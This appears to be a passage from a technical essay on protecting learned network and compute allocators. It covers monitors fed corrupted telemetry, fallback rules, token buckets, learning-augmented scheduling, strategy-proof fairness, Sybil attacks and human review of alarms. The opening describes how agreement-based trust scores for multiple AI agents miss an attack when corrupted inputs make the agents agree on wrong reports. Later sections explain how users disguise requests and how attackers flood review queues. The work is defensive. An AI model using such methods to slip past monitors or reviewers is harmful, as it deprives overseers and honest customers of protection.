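More monitors don't help if they all depend on corrupted channels. One proposal for networks run by several AI agents is to give each agent a trust score based on how well its report matches what the others expect. Al-Eryani tried this with five agents that drew correct conclusions from corrupted readings. Their scores never fell below 0.48, even as the network became heavily overloaded. When a single agent reported something wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The scores didn't reveal the attack because they measure agreement between agents, and the corrupted readings had led the agents to wrong reports that agreed with each other.

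### Measuring only what safety requires

The monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the network is on, which is a weaker requirement than determining the load of every cell.

Suppose safety depends on the total load, and the attacker can hide whether ten units are in cell A or cell B. The total is the same either way, so the monitor can still decide correctly. On the ring of six cells, the monitor could tolerate three corrupted channels instead of one when safety depended on the total load. It could tolerate two when safety depended on a single cell, and still only one when it depended on three cells. In a wider set of 32 modelled networks, a limit on total load helped in 78% of cases, but never in networks where load spreads in only one direction along a chain.

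The operator has to monitor the kind of overload they want to catch. A monitor that tracks only total load will miss an overload in one cell if the rest of the network is quiet.

Trusted counters can help more, because a base station can count the resource blocks it uses and the connections it admits without relying on data from the phones. The next table shows how many corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate on the ring when it had to determine the load of every cell.

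| Trusted counters | Any channel might be corrupt | Only phone measurements might be corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the limit is two corrupted channels if the monitor has to allow for corruption anywhere. If it knows that the attacker can't reach the counters, the limit is six, which is every phone channel in the network. The monitor can then discard the phone measurements, because three counters are enough to work out the load of all six cells over time. With only two counters, it still needs some of the phone measurements.

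The placement of the counters also matters. This ring tolerated two corrupted channels when two counters were in adjacent cells, but only one when they were on opposite sides. Al-Eryani warns against treating this as a rule, since another layout could reverse the result.

The calculation can also overstate how many corrupted channels the network can tolerate. An operator has to estimate the network model from measurements, and tiny errors in it can make undetectable overloads appear slightly detectable. With a model error of about 0.14%, the exact test gave a tolerance of three corrupted channels for the ring, when the true number was one. The test gave the correct number again when it ignored differences too small to measure.

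This is a preprint by a single author, and its results come from modelled networks with simplified behaviour. The method Al-Eryani used to sort through possible explanations is too slow for a live controller. The mathematics behind the sensor argument is well established, so the general warning is more reliable than the numbers, and three counters may not be enough on an operator's own network. The theorem also doesn't cover a dishonest base station, such as the rogue cell described earlier. The counters themselves may be false in that case, and a detector for false reports might still help.

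### True reports of a condition that someone caused

An attacker can also create the condition the monitor is meant to detect. If they bring many devices into one cell and start downloads on all of them, the devices will report heavy traffic and poor service. Authentication can't catch this, because every report is correct.

In this case, the monitor at least receives accurate information and can switch in time. Al-Eryani tested this on a simulated cell network where the attacker's devices added real sessions. The fallback kept the network safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period, but failed at 5 because it couldn't shed enough load. The monitor switched correctly in both cases.

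Anyone who can push the network to the trigger threshold can force the fallback whenever they like. A better detector doesn't prevent this, because switching is the correct response at that point. Raising the threshold makes the attack harder but leaves the fallback less room to recover. A surge of legitimate users can force the fallback in the same way.

### How good the fallback must be

If an attacker can trigger the fallback at will, the operator should plan for the level of service the fallback provides. When an allocator that scores 100 has a fallback that scores 50, an attacker can reliably halve performance. A fallback that scores 90 would limit the loss to 10%, leaving little reason to attack.

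A fallback rule's resource use can matter as much as its performance. In OnSlicing's tests, the simpler rule needed about 2.6 times the resources of the whole learned system. Suppose four slices each need 100 blocks under such a rule and 39 under the learned policy. The learned policy needs 156 blocks in total, so the operator builds 200. If one slice falls back, the total rises to 217, and at least one slice gets less than it needs. Part of the capacity that a learned allocator saves is therefore the spare capacity its fallback needs.

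The fallback also needs measurements that the attacker can't easily change. The false reports that confused the learned allocator can mislead even a simple xApp that grants an extra block for every reported shortfall. Sha's conditions for a simple component include protection from faults in the complex one and enough time to run. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a paper on robots, adds that the main controller must account for the fallback's limits before the alarm, because afterwards the fallback may have no safe option left.

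Even a familiar rule may not suit the situation in which it has to take over. Meta uses several algorithms to control sending rates in its data centres, with the widely used Cubic as the default. *CCAaaS* (2026) explains why engineers couldn't simply return existing connections to Cubic when a new algorithm proved faulty. Some connections were already set up to use congestion marks, which routers put on packets as an early warning. Standard Cubic treats every mark as a lost packet, so it would have slowed these connections too much. The engineers had to extend Cubic to handle the marks correctly and take over connections from any of the other algorithms.

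Operators can find such problems by practising the switch to the fallback. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes drills and simulations before deployment for fallbacks in power grids, buildings and traffic lights. For traffic lights, the fallback is a fixed signal timetable. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) warns that running a baseline alongside the learned model doesn't by itself give a system a proven guarantee. It recommends that evaluations report how often the fallback was active, together with performance and violations. That figure would also show an operator how much of a good safety record was due to the learned allocator rather than the fallback.

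## Allocation limits that hold when the prediction is wrong

A fallback rule helps only after a monitor detects a problem. Operators can also set limits that apply to every decision, which reduce the damage from a disguised flow or a false estimate even if nobody detects it.

### Token buckets

A token bucket limits how much one customer can send. The bucket holds up to b credits, traditionally called tokens, and gains r credits per second. Each megabit the customer sends uses one credit. Once the bucket is empty, further traffic has to wait, or the network drops it. In any period of t seconds, the customer can therefore send at most

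r × t + b

A token bucket with a rate of r = 10 megabits per second and a burst of b = 5 megabits lets through at most 605 megabits in a minute. Disguising a download as a video call doesn't change the limit, because the bucket counts only volume. The condition for the non-queue-building mark in RFC 9956 has the same form, with a burst of one packet.

A separate bucket for each customer also handles disguised traffic better than the overall cap on urgent traffic in the earlier 100-unit example. Suppose each customer may send at most 5 units as urgent, the network treats any excess as ordinary traffic, and every genuine urgent user needs fewer than 5 units. The cheat then gets 14.3 of its 20 units, compared with 12.7 if it labels its traffic honestly and 20 if nothing limits the disguise. The genuine urgent users keep all 30 of their units.

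Buckets fully protect other customers only if the network can carry everyone's limit at once. Ten customers with the settings above fit on a 100-megabit-per-second link, but if they all burst together, they create a 50-megabit queue, which adds half a second of delay. An operator that has sold the same link to thirty customers because most are usually idle still needs a rule for dividing it when they are all busy.

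An operator of AI models could give each user a refilling allowance of computing time and deduct the time each request actually took. A user who made a long request look short might still jump the queue, but would use up their allowance just as fast as an honest user.

### Minimum shares, caps and gradual changes

Other limits apply to the learned allocator itself. Suppose five slices share 100 units, and the operator guarantees each slice 10 units and caps it at 40. Short code checks every decision and corrects any that break these limits. No slice gets less than 10 units, however wrong the prediction is.

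Suppose five slices share 100 units of capacity, and each is guaranteed at least 10. If the allocator wrongly predicts low demand for a slice that needs 30, the slice still gets 10 units, but that may be far too little. Raising the minimum to 15 gives more protection but leaves the allocator only 25 units to distribute instead of 50. At 20, the predictions have no effect because every slice always gets the same share. The operator can lend out the unused part of a guarantee, provided it can take the capacity back quickly.

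The operator can also limit how fast an allocation changes. If a slice's share can move by at most 5 units per interval, a false report that misleads the allocator for two intervals can take at most 10 units from the slice. But when genuine demand jumps from 30 to 60 units, the allocator needs six intervals to catch up, and it corrects its mistakes just as slowly. Allowing fast increases and slow decreases would help with surges, but the attacker who keeps idle servers running with short bursts exploits this combination.

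These limits also apply when the prediction is right, so a cap can block genuine demand in an emergency even if the allocator forecast the emergency perfectly.

### Consistency and robustness

*Learned Systems Security*, by Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022), describes an attack on ALEX, a learned index that finds records in a database. ALEX is fast on average but has no worst-case limits, and crafted inputs made its memory use grow exponentially. It crashed within seconds on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and in about ten minutes on one with 512. Another learned index, PGM, has worst-case limits, which can mitigate attacks of this kind, but an attacker could still learn about other users' data by timing queries.

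*Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem* (2024) notes that methods designed purely for the worst case are often overly conservative and may perform poorly on average.

Algorithms with predictions are designed to perform well on average and also have a worst-case limit. They are judged by a ratio, which is the quantity being minimized, such as total delay, divided by the lowest value possible for someone who knew the future. A ratio of 1 is perfect. Consistency is the highest this ratio can be when the prediction is correct, and robustness is the highest it can be when the prediction is arbitrarily wrong.

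### Deciding when to reserve a server

Suppose a company can rent a server for $1 per day or reserve it permanently for $100. If it needs the server for fewer than 100 days, it should rent, but it doesn't know how long it will need it.

Without a forecast, the company can rent for 99 days and reserve on day 100, which guarantees that it never pays more than about twice the minimum. If it trusts a forecast completely, it reserves at once when the forecast is 100 days or more and otherwise rents for as long as the need lasts. It then pays the minimum if the forecast is correct. But if the forecast is 50 days and the company needs the server for 5,000 days, it pays 50 times the minimum.

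Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, prove limits for a compromise between the two. Let b be the price of reserving and λ a number between 0 and 1 that the company chooses:

- if the forecast is at least b days, reserve at the start of day λb;
- if the forecast is shorter, reserve at the start of day b/λ.

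Both days are rounded up. The consistency is 1 + λ and the robustness is 1 + 1/λ. The table shows a check of both values for b = 100.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long forecast: day of reservation | 50 | 20 |
| Total cost after reserving | 149 | 119 |
| Ratio if the need really is long | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| Ratio if the need ends on the day of reservation | 2.98 | 5.95 |
| Short forecast: day of reservation | 200 | 500 |
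| Ratio if the need lasts at least that long | 2.99 | 5.99 |
| Proven limits (consistency, robustness) | 1.5, 3 | 1.2, 6 |

With a small λ, the rule relies more on the forecast, so the company pays less when the forecast is right and more when it is wrong. Kumar and colleagues show that the same limits hold when the number of servers needed changes from day to day, as long as the rule treats each additional server as a separate decision.

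These limits hold even if an attacker controls both the forecast and the demand. The attacker could send traffic until the company reserves a server and then stop, but with λ = 0.5 the company would pay at most three times the minimum cost of serving that demand. But that minimum includes the cost of serving the attacker's requests. If fake requests keep a server busy for 300 days, reserving it counts as the right decision, and the limits don't reduce what the company spends on it.

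Choosing the day at random gives a better compromise. With λ of about 0.41, the average cost is at most 1.22 times the minimum when the forecast is right and at most about three times the minimum when it is wrong. These limits assume that demand doesn't react to the random choice. An attacker who can see when the company reserves, and stops sending traffic at that moment, can push the average cost above them.

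In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, with needs lasting 1 to 400 days, the rule with λ = 0.5 had a lower average cost than the best method without forecasts, even when forecast errors had a standard deviation of up to 200 days.

### Keeping part of a machine for equal sharing

Kumar and colleagues also combine two ways of scheduling jobs on one machine. The combined scheduler gives a fraction λ of the machine's time to the job with the shortest predicted length and divides the rest equally among all unfinished jobs. A high λ means more trust in the prediction, the opposite of its meaning in the server rule.

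When predictions are correct, running the shortest job first minimizes total completion time, and doing so on a fraction λ of the machine takes at most 1/λ times as long. Sharing a whole machine equally among the jobs gives at most twice the optimal total completion time, so sharing the remaining fraction gives at most 2/(1 − λ) times the optimum. Time that one method spends on a job can only help the other, so both limits still hold when the two methods run together.

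The next table applies this to the earlier example of three jobs that need 10, 2 and 1 minutes, with λ = 0.5. It shows the average time until a job finishes.

| Rule | Honest estimates | 10-minute job claims 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted job first | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Equal sharing | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Half of the machine for each | 6.1 | 9.7 |

The combined rule performs slightly worse when everyone is honest, but it limits the damage when someone lies. It also removes the benefit of lying in this case. The long job takes 13 minutes with or without the lie, whereas under shortest-first the lie lets it finish after 10 minutes.

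The proven limits are much looser than these results. At λ = 0.8, a tighter proof by Kumar and colleagues gives a consistency of 1.125 but a robustness of 10. A promise of at most ten times the best possible delay would do little to reassure a customer. Equal sharing alone never exceeds a ratio of 2, and *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) gives its exact limit for two jobs as 4/3. In a simulation with 50 jobs and λ = 0.5, the combined scheduler did no worse than equal sharing even when the predictions were very poor, although its proven limit is 4.

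The proofs also assume that all jobs are present at the start and that pausing a job has no overhead. But on a chip that runs a language model, a paused request still takes up memory.

### The average cost of a wrong prediction

An operator may care more about ordinary errors than about the worst case. For this, Mitzenmacher (2019), in *Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction*, proposes the price of misprediction, which is the expected wait when a scheduler uses predictions divided by the expected wait when the same scheduler has exact information. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020), a survey, notes that this scheduler may not be the best possible one, even with exact information.

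In Mitzenmacher's simplest example, jobs are either short or long, and a long job takes k times as long as a short one. If the predictor mislabels a fraction p of the short jobs and q of the long ones, the price for a large batch is at most

1 + (p + q) × (√k − 1) / 2

With k = 9 and 10% errors of each kind, the average wait is at most 20% longer than with exact information. It could be twice as long if the labels gave no information, either because they were random (p = q = 0.5) or because every long job passed as short (q = 1, p = 0), so that all jobs had the same label.

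Even weak predictions can help a lot. Mitzenmacher also considers jobs of widely varying length whose predictions are right on average but very noisy. Scheduling by these predictions makes the average wait 4/3 as long as it would be with exact lengths, compared with twice as long for a scheduler that ignores length.

These figures are based on the errors an operator expects. If users learn to add text that makes long requests look short, the error rates change and the operator has to recalculate the figures. Robustness limits still hold when error rates change, but they are little help in predicting performance on an ordinary day.

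### Scheduling for language models

A language-model scheduler must also decide how much memory each answer might need. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, Ye and Zhou, 2025) assumes that a predictor gives a minimum and maximum length for each answer. The cautious method reserves enough memory for the maximum length, so it never runs out.

Their example has five requests, each with a prompt of one token and a predicted answer of one to four tokens, and a chip with memory for ten tokens. All the answers turn out to be one token long. A scheduler that knew this would run all five together, for a total delay of 5 steps. The cautious method reserves five tokens per request, so it can run only two at a time. The requests finish after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 steps, for a total delay of 9 steps.

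The adaptive alternative first assumes that each answer will be its minimum length. If memory runs out, it cancels some requests and restarts them later, using the number of tokens already written as the new minimum. Consider a simplified case with a very large memory, prompts that take up no space, and a longest possible answer 100 times the length of the shortest. Compared with a scheduler that knows every length, the cautious method can be at least 550 times slower, while the adaptive method is at most about 5.2 times slower.

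A user who makes an answer look short doesn't break this guarantee, because a minimum that is too low is still a correct minimum. But the guarantee covers only the total delay, so that user can still start ahead of honest users. The method provides some protection against this because it cancels the requests with the lowest minimums first when memory runs out, so that user is likely to lose the work done on their request.

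*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) takes a different approach, because the same prompt can produce answers of very different lengths. Its authors generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. On average, the length that only a tenth of the answers exceeded was 4.6 times the median. Their scheduler, TIE, therefore predicts a range of lengths and ranks requests by

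expected length + β × average length of the longest 10% of answers

where β rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue grows. With β = 0.3, a request with an expected length of 300 tokens scores 480 if its longest answers average 600, and 750 if they average 1,500. TIE reduced the delay per token by a factor of 2.31 compared with the best alternative tested. This is an experimental result without a worst-case guarantee, and a suffix that lowered the whole predicted range would still lower the score.

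TIE has one rule that works whatever the prediction is. Every 30 seconds of waiting reduces a request's score by 10%, so a long request eventually runs. But a request that starts with a score of 500 has to wait about 15 minutes before it ranks ahead of a newly arrived disguised request with a score of 20. Few chatbot users would wait that long.

### Making false demands unprofitable

An operator can also remove the incentive for users to lie about how much they need. For a single resource, max-min fairness does this. Each of n users is guaranteed up to 1/n of the resource, and whatever some users don't need goes to the others. If one of three users wants only 20%, the other two can have 40% each. Users gain nothing by asking for more than they need, so the rule is strategy-proof.

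*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to computing jobs that need several resources at once. A user's dominant resource is the one they use the largest fraction of, and the scheduler equalises these fractions across users.

In Ghodsi and colleagues' example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so memory is user 1's dominant resource (4/18 is more than 1/9). Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so processors are user 2's dominant resource. If user 1 runs three tasks and user 2 runs two, each has two thirds of their dominant resource (12 of the 18 gigabytes for user 1 and 6 of the 9 processors for user 2), and no processor is idle.

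Now suppose user 2 lies. Claiming 2 gigabytes per task changes nothing, because processors are still dominant. Claiming 4 processors per task makes user 2 worse off. The scheduler would give it 6 processors but only 1.5 gigabytes, enough for one and a half real tasks. (The example allows fractions of a task.)

Other sensible rules don't have this property. Ghodsi and colleagues compare their rule with a market in which each user starts with an equal share of every resource and trades. In that market, the false claim of 2 gigabytes raises user 2's share of the processors from 55% to 60%. They also describe real cases of gaming, including one at a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example at 80% utilisation. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target.

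The rule's allocation may not fit when the resources are split across servers. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) divides the same 9 processors and 18 gigabytes between two servers, one with 1 processor and 14 gigabytes and the other with 8 processors and 4 gigabytes. User 1 can then fit only two tasks, so the allocation above is impossible. The paper's version of the rule takes the servers' sizes into account and is still strategy-proof.

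Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, argue that strategy-proofness "proves unimportant" when jobs come and go at random. They prefer proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' rates. For the two users above, this gives the same result as trading, so user 2 could gain from the same lie. Bonald and Roberts' argument is reasonable for a cluster whose users rarely try to manipulate it, but weaker for a public service where someone can test which claims work.

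### One customer posing as many

Most of these limits apply per customer, so a cheat can get around them with a Sybil attack, which means opening more accounts. Someone with ten accounts gets ten token buckets. Dominant resource fairness is vulnerable too. If user 2 opens a second account and describes its tasks truthfully in both, the scheduler equalises three fractions instead of two, so user 2 runs 2.4 tasks instead of 2, and user 1 runs 1.8 instead of 3.

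An allocation rule alone can rarely stop participants from gaining by creating extra identities. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) studies how to assign a private good when identities are easy to create. Many rules are possible if each participant has one identity, from giving everyone an equal chance to giving the good to the highest bidder. Only one rule remains if extra identities must never help.

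Operators therefore try to make accounts expensive, for example by asking for a phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, examine what happens when one number can verify several accounts. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has a further cost c, then g accounts cost

K × (g ÷ m, rounded up) + g × c

Suppose a phone number costs 1 euro and supports five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents. A cheat needs 20 numbers to open 100 accounts, so the total is 30 euros, not the 110 an operator might expect if it assumed one number per account. If each account gets 10 megabits per second, the cheat gets a gigabit per second for 30 euros.

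Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that assuming each account needs its own phone number overstates the cheat's cost by 1.6 to 4.3 times. They also modelled a 2023 change to Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity network, that raised the limit on relays per internet address from two to eight. In their model, the change lowered the cost of one kind of attack by 8% to 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to a relay.

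Maleki and colleagues recommend limiting how many accounts can share a phone number. If the limit is low enough, a cheat no longer saves money by sharing one number across accounts, and an honest customer with one account pays the same as before. A family or small office that shares a number might have to buy more.

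## Human review of unusual inputs

A limit on accounts per phone number will sometimes block a family with a good reason to exceed it, and a cap on urgent traffic can hold back rescue services during a flood. Someone with the authority to make exceptions can correct these errors and check things no allocator measures, such as whether a festival is really taking place. But human reviewers are slow and expensive and make mistakes too, so an operator has to choose carefully which cases to send them.

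### Decisions slow enough for a person

xApps act too fast for a person to approve each decision. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and flight decks, made a broader argument. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more measurements into account, the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall.

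Taking over by hand is no easier. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm hasn't had that time. She concludes that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs.

People can still decide slower matters. The times in the last four rows are rough.

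| Decision | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing resource blocks | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Set limits in advance and examine records afterwards |
| Adding servers or changing routes | 15 seconds to several minutes | The same, and stop a strange series of changes |
| Raising a customer's quota | Minutes to hours | Decide the case |
| Admitting a new class of traffic | Days | Decide the case and order tests |
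| Buying a lot of capacity | Days to months | Approve or refuse the order |
| Choosing data for retraining | Until the next training run | Keep or remove doubtful periods |

Checking retraining data is a good use of a reviewer's time, because altered measurements in it can affect every later decision. Automatically removing every unusual period would also remove the real surges, so the forecaster would never learn to handle them.

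Approval for large purchases has to be quick enough that people ask for it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which revisits Bainbridge's paper, warns that cheap cloud computing can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures.

### From alarm to decision

A review can follow six steps:

1. The monitor flags an unusual request or measurement.
2. The allocator gives the customer a safe provisional allocation.
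3. The reviewer gets evidence from sources that the customer can't alter.
4. The reviewer approves, changes or refuses the request.
5. The system records the decision and the evidence behind it.
6. Engineers update the rule if similar cases are likely to come up again.

The provisional allocation should do little harm whichever way the reviewer decides. Suppose a customer with a quota of 30 units suddenly asks for 60, and 15 units of the link are idle. The operator can leave the customer its 30 units and lend it the 15 idle ones for an hour, taking them back if anyone else needs them. The customer then has 45 of the 60 units while it waits for the review, and nobody else has lost anything if the request turns out to be false.

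When there is no idle capacity, the operator has to decide which user would be harmed more by a shortage. A hospital might get all 60 units immediately and be checked afterwards, while an overnight backup can wait. Any provisional allocation needs an expiry time so that it doesn't become permanent if reviewers forget the case.

The third step matters because a reviewer who sees only corrupted telemetry can be misled as the monitor was. Bilal and colleagues suggest comparing performance figures, logs and traces of individual requests, and seeking further confirmation when they disagree. Agreement doesn't prove that the measurements are true, because false sensor readings can also match.

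Reviewers may find the best evidence about an unusual input outside the telemetry. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, where analysts check alarms about possible attacks. One interviewee described a huge and unusual amount of ICMP traffic, the diagnostic messages that network equipment sends. The networking team, who sat next to the analysts, could not identify it. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. A list of recent changes would have explained the traffic much faster than more measurements. Someone reviewing an allocator's alarms would benefit from a calendar of public events and a contact at each large customer.

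For the fifth step, Bilal and colleagues want the record to include the policy version in force, the source of each piece of evidence, the proposed and actual changes, and the results of any checks. They also recommend logging approvals, modifications, refusals, overrides and emergency bypasses separately. If the log shows that reviewers approve almost everything, either the monitor is flagging the wrong cases or the reviewers have stopped looking closely.

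### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the reviewer and of the delay:

p × q × L > R + W

Here p is the chance that the provisional allocation is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer then corrects it, and L is the loss that a correction can still prevent. R is the cost of the reviewer's time, and W is the loss caused by waiting.

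Suppose p is 10%, q is 80% and L is €500. The review then prevents an expected loss of €40. If it takes five minutes and the reviewer costs €1 per minute, it is worthwhile as long as waiting costs less than €35. Suppose each minute of waiting also costs €1, because a genuine customer is short of capacity. With six cases ahead, the decision takes 35 minutes and the cost of waiting cancels the benefit, so the same case is worth reviewing only when the queue is shorter.

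L can also shrink while the case waits. If a surge lasts 20 minutes and the reviewer reaches the case 30 minutes after it starts, the decision can only affect refunds, records and future rules.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that answers questions with a language model and can pass any question to a human expert. The paper proves that, in its model, the best policy is to pass on a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the combined cost of the review and the delay it adds for later questions.

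That extra delay grows faster than the queue. If experts finish one case per round, four queued cases wait a total of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 rounds. Doubling the queue to eight raises the total to 36.

The model assumes that experts are always right, which means q is 1 and a review never makes a correct decision worse. Real reviewers miss some problems and overturn some good allocations, so the formula above somewhat overstates the benefit of review.

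### The daily workload

An allocator that decides every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 decisions a day. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewers will face 864 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these would take 72 hours to review, or six hours each for twelve people. If the monitor also raises 10 genuine alarms a day, only about one alarm in 87 will be genuine.

Real monitoring systems can produce far more. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one security operations centre over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day.

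Grouping related alarms into cases cuts the work considerably. One strange event usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so it can trigger many alarms. Suppose the 864 false alarms come from 72 events and the 10 genuine ones from 5. Reviewers then have 77 cases instead of 874 alarms, and about one case in 15 is genuine. At five minutes per case, the review takes about six and a half hours. A case with 12 alarms may take longer than five minutes, but it rarely takes the hour needed to review each alarm separately.

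But one decision now covers many requests, so a cheat could time a false request to coincide with a real surge and have the reviewer approve both together.

Reviewers can also start with the cases where a mistake would cost the most. The table shows four invented cases.

| Case | Chance the provisional allocation is wrong | Loss if wrong | Review time | Expected loss per minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
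| One odd flow | 60% | €1 | 5 minutes | €0.12 |
| New traffic class | 50% | €200 | 10 minutes | €10 |
| Higher quota for a week | 20% | €1,500 | 10 minutes | €30 |
| Large order for servers | 5% | €40,000 | 40 minutes | €50 |

Sorting these cases by suspicion would reverse the correct order. The odd flow is the most suspicious, but reviewing it costs €5 and saves at most 60 cents on average. The server order is probably fine, but it warrants a 40-minute review. A dishonest customer might split one large false claim into a hundred small ones to avoid review, so the operator should add up each customer's possible loss before ranking.

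### Choosing cases when reviewers are busy

Learning to defer is the study of when an automated system should pass a decision to a person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that methods of the time ignored limits on how much work people can do. If one fraud analyst is better than their colleagues at every kind of case, such a method sends that analyst every case, when it would be better to send only the hardest ones. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore sets a maximum number of cases for each person in each period. The length of the period matters because a team that can handle 3,000 cases in a month can't handle them all on the first day.

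*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) uses the review queue to decide which social media posts people review. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms commonly estimate how harmful a post is and send it to a person if the estimate falls between two fixed thresholds.

Lykouris and Weng object that borderline cases aren't always the most valuable ones to review. Consider two kinds of capacity request:

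- **Kind A.** Half the requests are false and cost 1 unit if granted. The other half are genuine and cost 1 unit if refused. Without review, the operator loses 0.5 units per request on average, whether it grants or refuses them all.
- **Kind B.** A fifth are false and cost 10 units if granted. The rest are genuine and cost 1 unit if refused. Granting them all loses 2 units on average and refusing them all loses 0.8, so the operator refuses.

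Kind A is exactly on the borderline, but a perfect reviewer would save only 0.5 units per request, compared with 0.8 for kind B.

The BACID rule sends a case to review if the loss that a review can prevent, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar cases already waiting. With a weight of 10, it would send a kind A request to review while fewer than five such requests were waiting, and a kind B request while fewer than eight were. The threshold for review therefore rises automatically as similar cases accumulate. In simulations, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

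Operators rarely know these probabilities in advance, and they mainly learn the truth about cases that someone reviews. If a system accepts a kind of request too readily at first, it stops sending those requests to reviewers, and nobody discovers the mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* describes the same problem in fraud detection, where a company that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was fraudulent. Likewise, an operator that refuses extra capacity may never learn whether the customer needed it.

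Saketos and colleagues deal with this by setting the system's assumed accuracy near the lowest value consistent with the reviews so far, starting at zero before any reviews. In a run of 50,000 questions, 20 reviews that all confirm the model's answers would raise the assumed accuracy to only 52%, and 200 would raise it to 94%. The system therefore sends many answers for review early on and fewer as evidence accumulates. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the review queue into account was essential when experts couldn't keep up, but didn't help when they cleared every question before the next one arrived.

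All of this assumes that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same over time. That assumption fails if someone finds a new way to disguise traffic that the model accepts with high confidence. An operator can guard against this by also reviewing a small random sample of unflagged requests.

### Filling the queue on purpose

An attacker can flood reviewers with alarms, because an alarm may take almost no effort to trigger but five minutes to review. Suppose one reviewer handles 12 cases an hour in order of arrival, and an attacker triggers 120 alarms in the first hour. By the end of that hour, 108 cases, or nine hours of work, are waiting. A false request that arrives next keeps its provisional allocation for those nine hours. A generous provisional allocation benefits the attacker, while a strict one hurts honest customers who need a quick exception.

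Limiting the queue's length doesn't solve this. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system has to accept the language model's answer whenever the queue is full, so an attacker who could keep the queue full would disable human review for everyone.

BACID would partly limit the flood, because it raises the threshold for review only for the kind of case that is piling up. But it also assigns reviewers next to the kind with the most waiting cases, adjusted for difficulty, so the flood would still take up much of their time. Neither study covers attackers.

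Ranking by possible loss is more robust because it puts a flood of trivial alarms at the bottom of the list. To stay near the top, an attacker has to make large requests, which are easier to trace and may require a deposit or a contract. The operator can also limit each customer to one open case at a time, though an attacker with many accounts can get around that.

### How well people judge alarms

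People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing them. She therefore wanted an automatic alarm to monitor the display.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish misuse, where people rely on automation too much, from disuse, where they ignore it. Misuse includes automation bias, which means accepting a machine's recommendation without properly weighing other evidence. Disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the real problem is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites earlier research indicating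 that an alarm may improve a person's performance only if false alarms are fairly infrequent.

The security analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study have worked with such alarms for years. One said that 99% of their alarms were false and that they still had to look at them all. Most of these weren't technical errors. The analysts used "false alarm" for cases where nothing relevant had happened, and "benign trigger" for cases where the alarm correctly detected a condition that had an innocent cause. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The analysts couldn't safely turn that alarm off.

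A monitor that flags a festival crowd produces the same kind of alarm. Information about the festival would remove the alarm, but a more accurate detector wouldn't, because the traffic really is unusual.

The 99% figure comes from a single analyst, and others gave different numbers. When the same researchers surveyed 20 practitioners, one reported that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

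Even experienced staff make mistakes. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre alarms from their own workplace. In 83% of cases, the employees correctly judged whether the alarm indicated a real problem, but they rarely gave a correct justification.

An accuracy of 83% is too low when very few alarms are genuine. If reviewers were equally accurate on genuine and false alarms, they would recognise about 8 of the 10 genuine alarms in the earlier example, but wrongly confirm about 147 of the 864 false ones. Only about one in 19 of the customers they acted against would have done anything wrong. Network reviewers might be more or less accurate than these 12 people, but a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms has to be very accurate to avoid acting against more honest customers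 than cheats.

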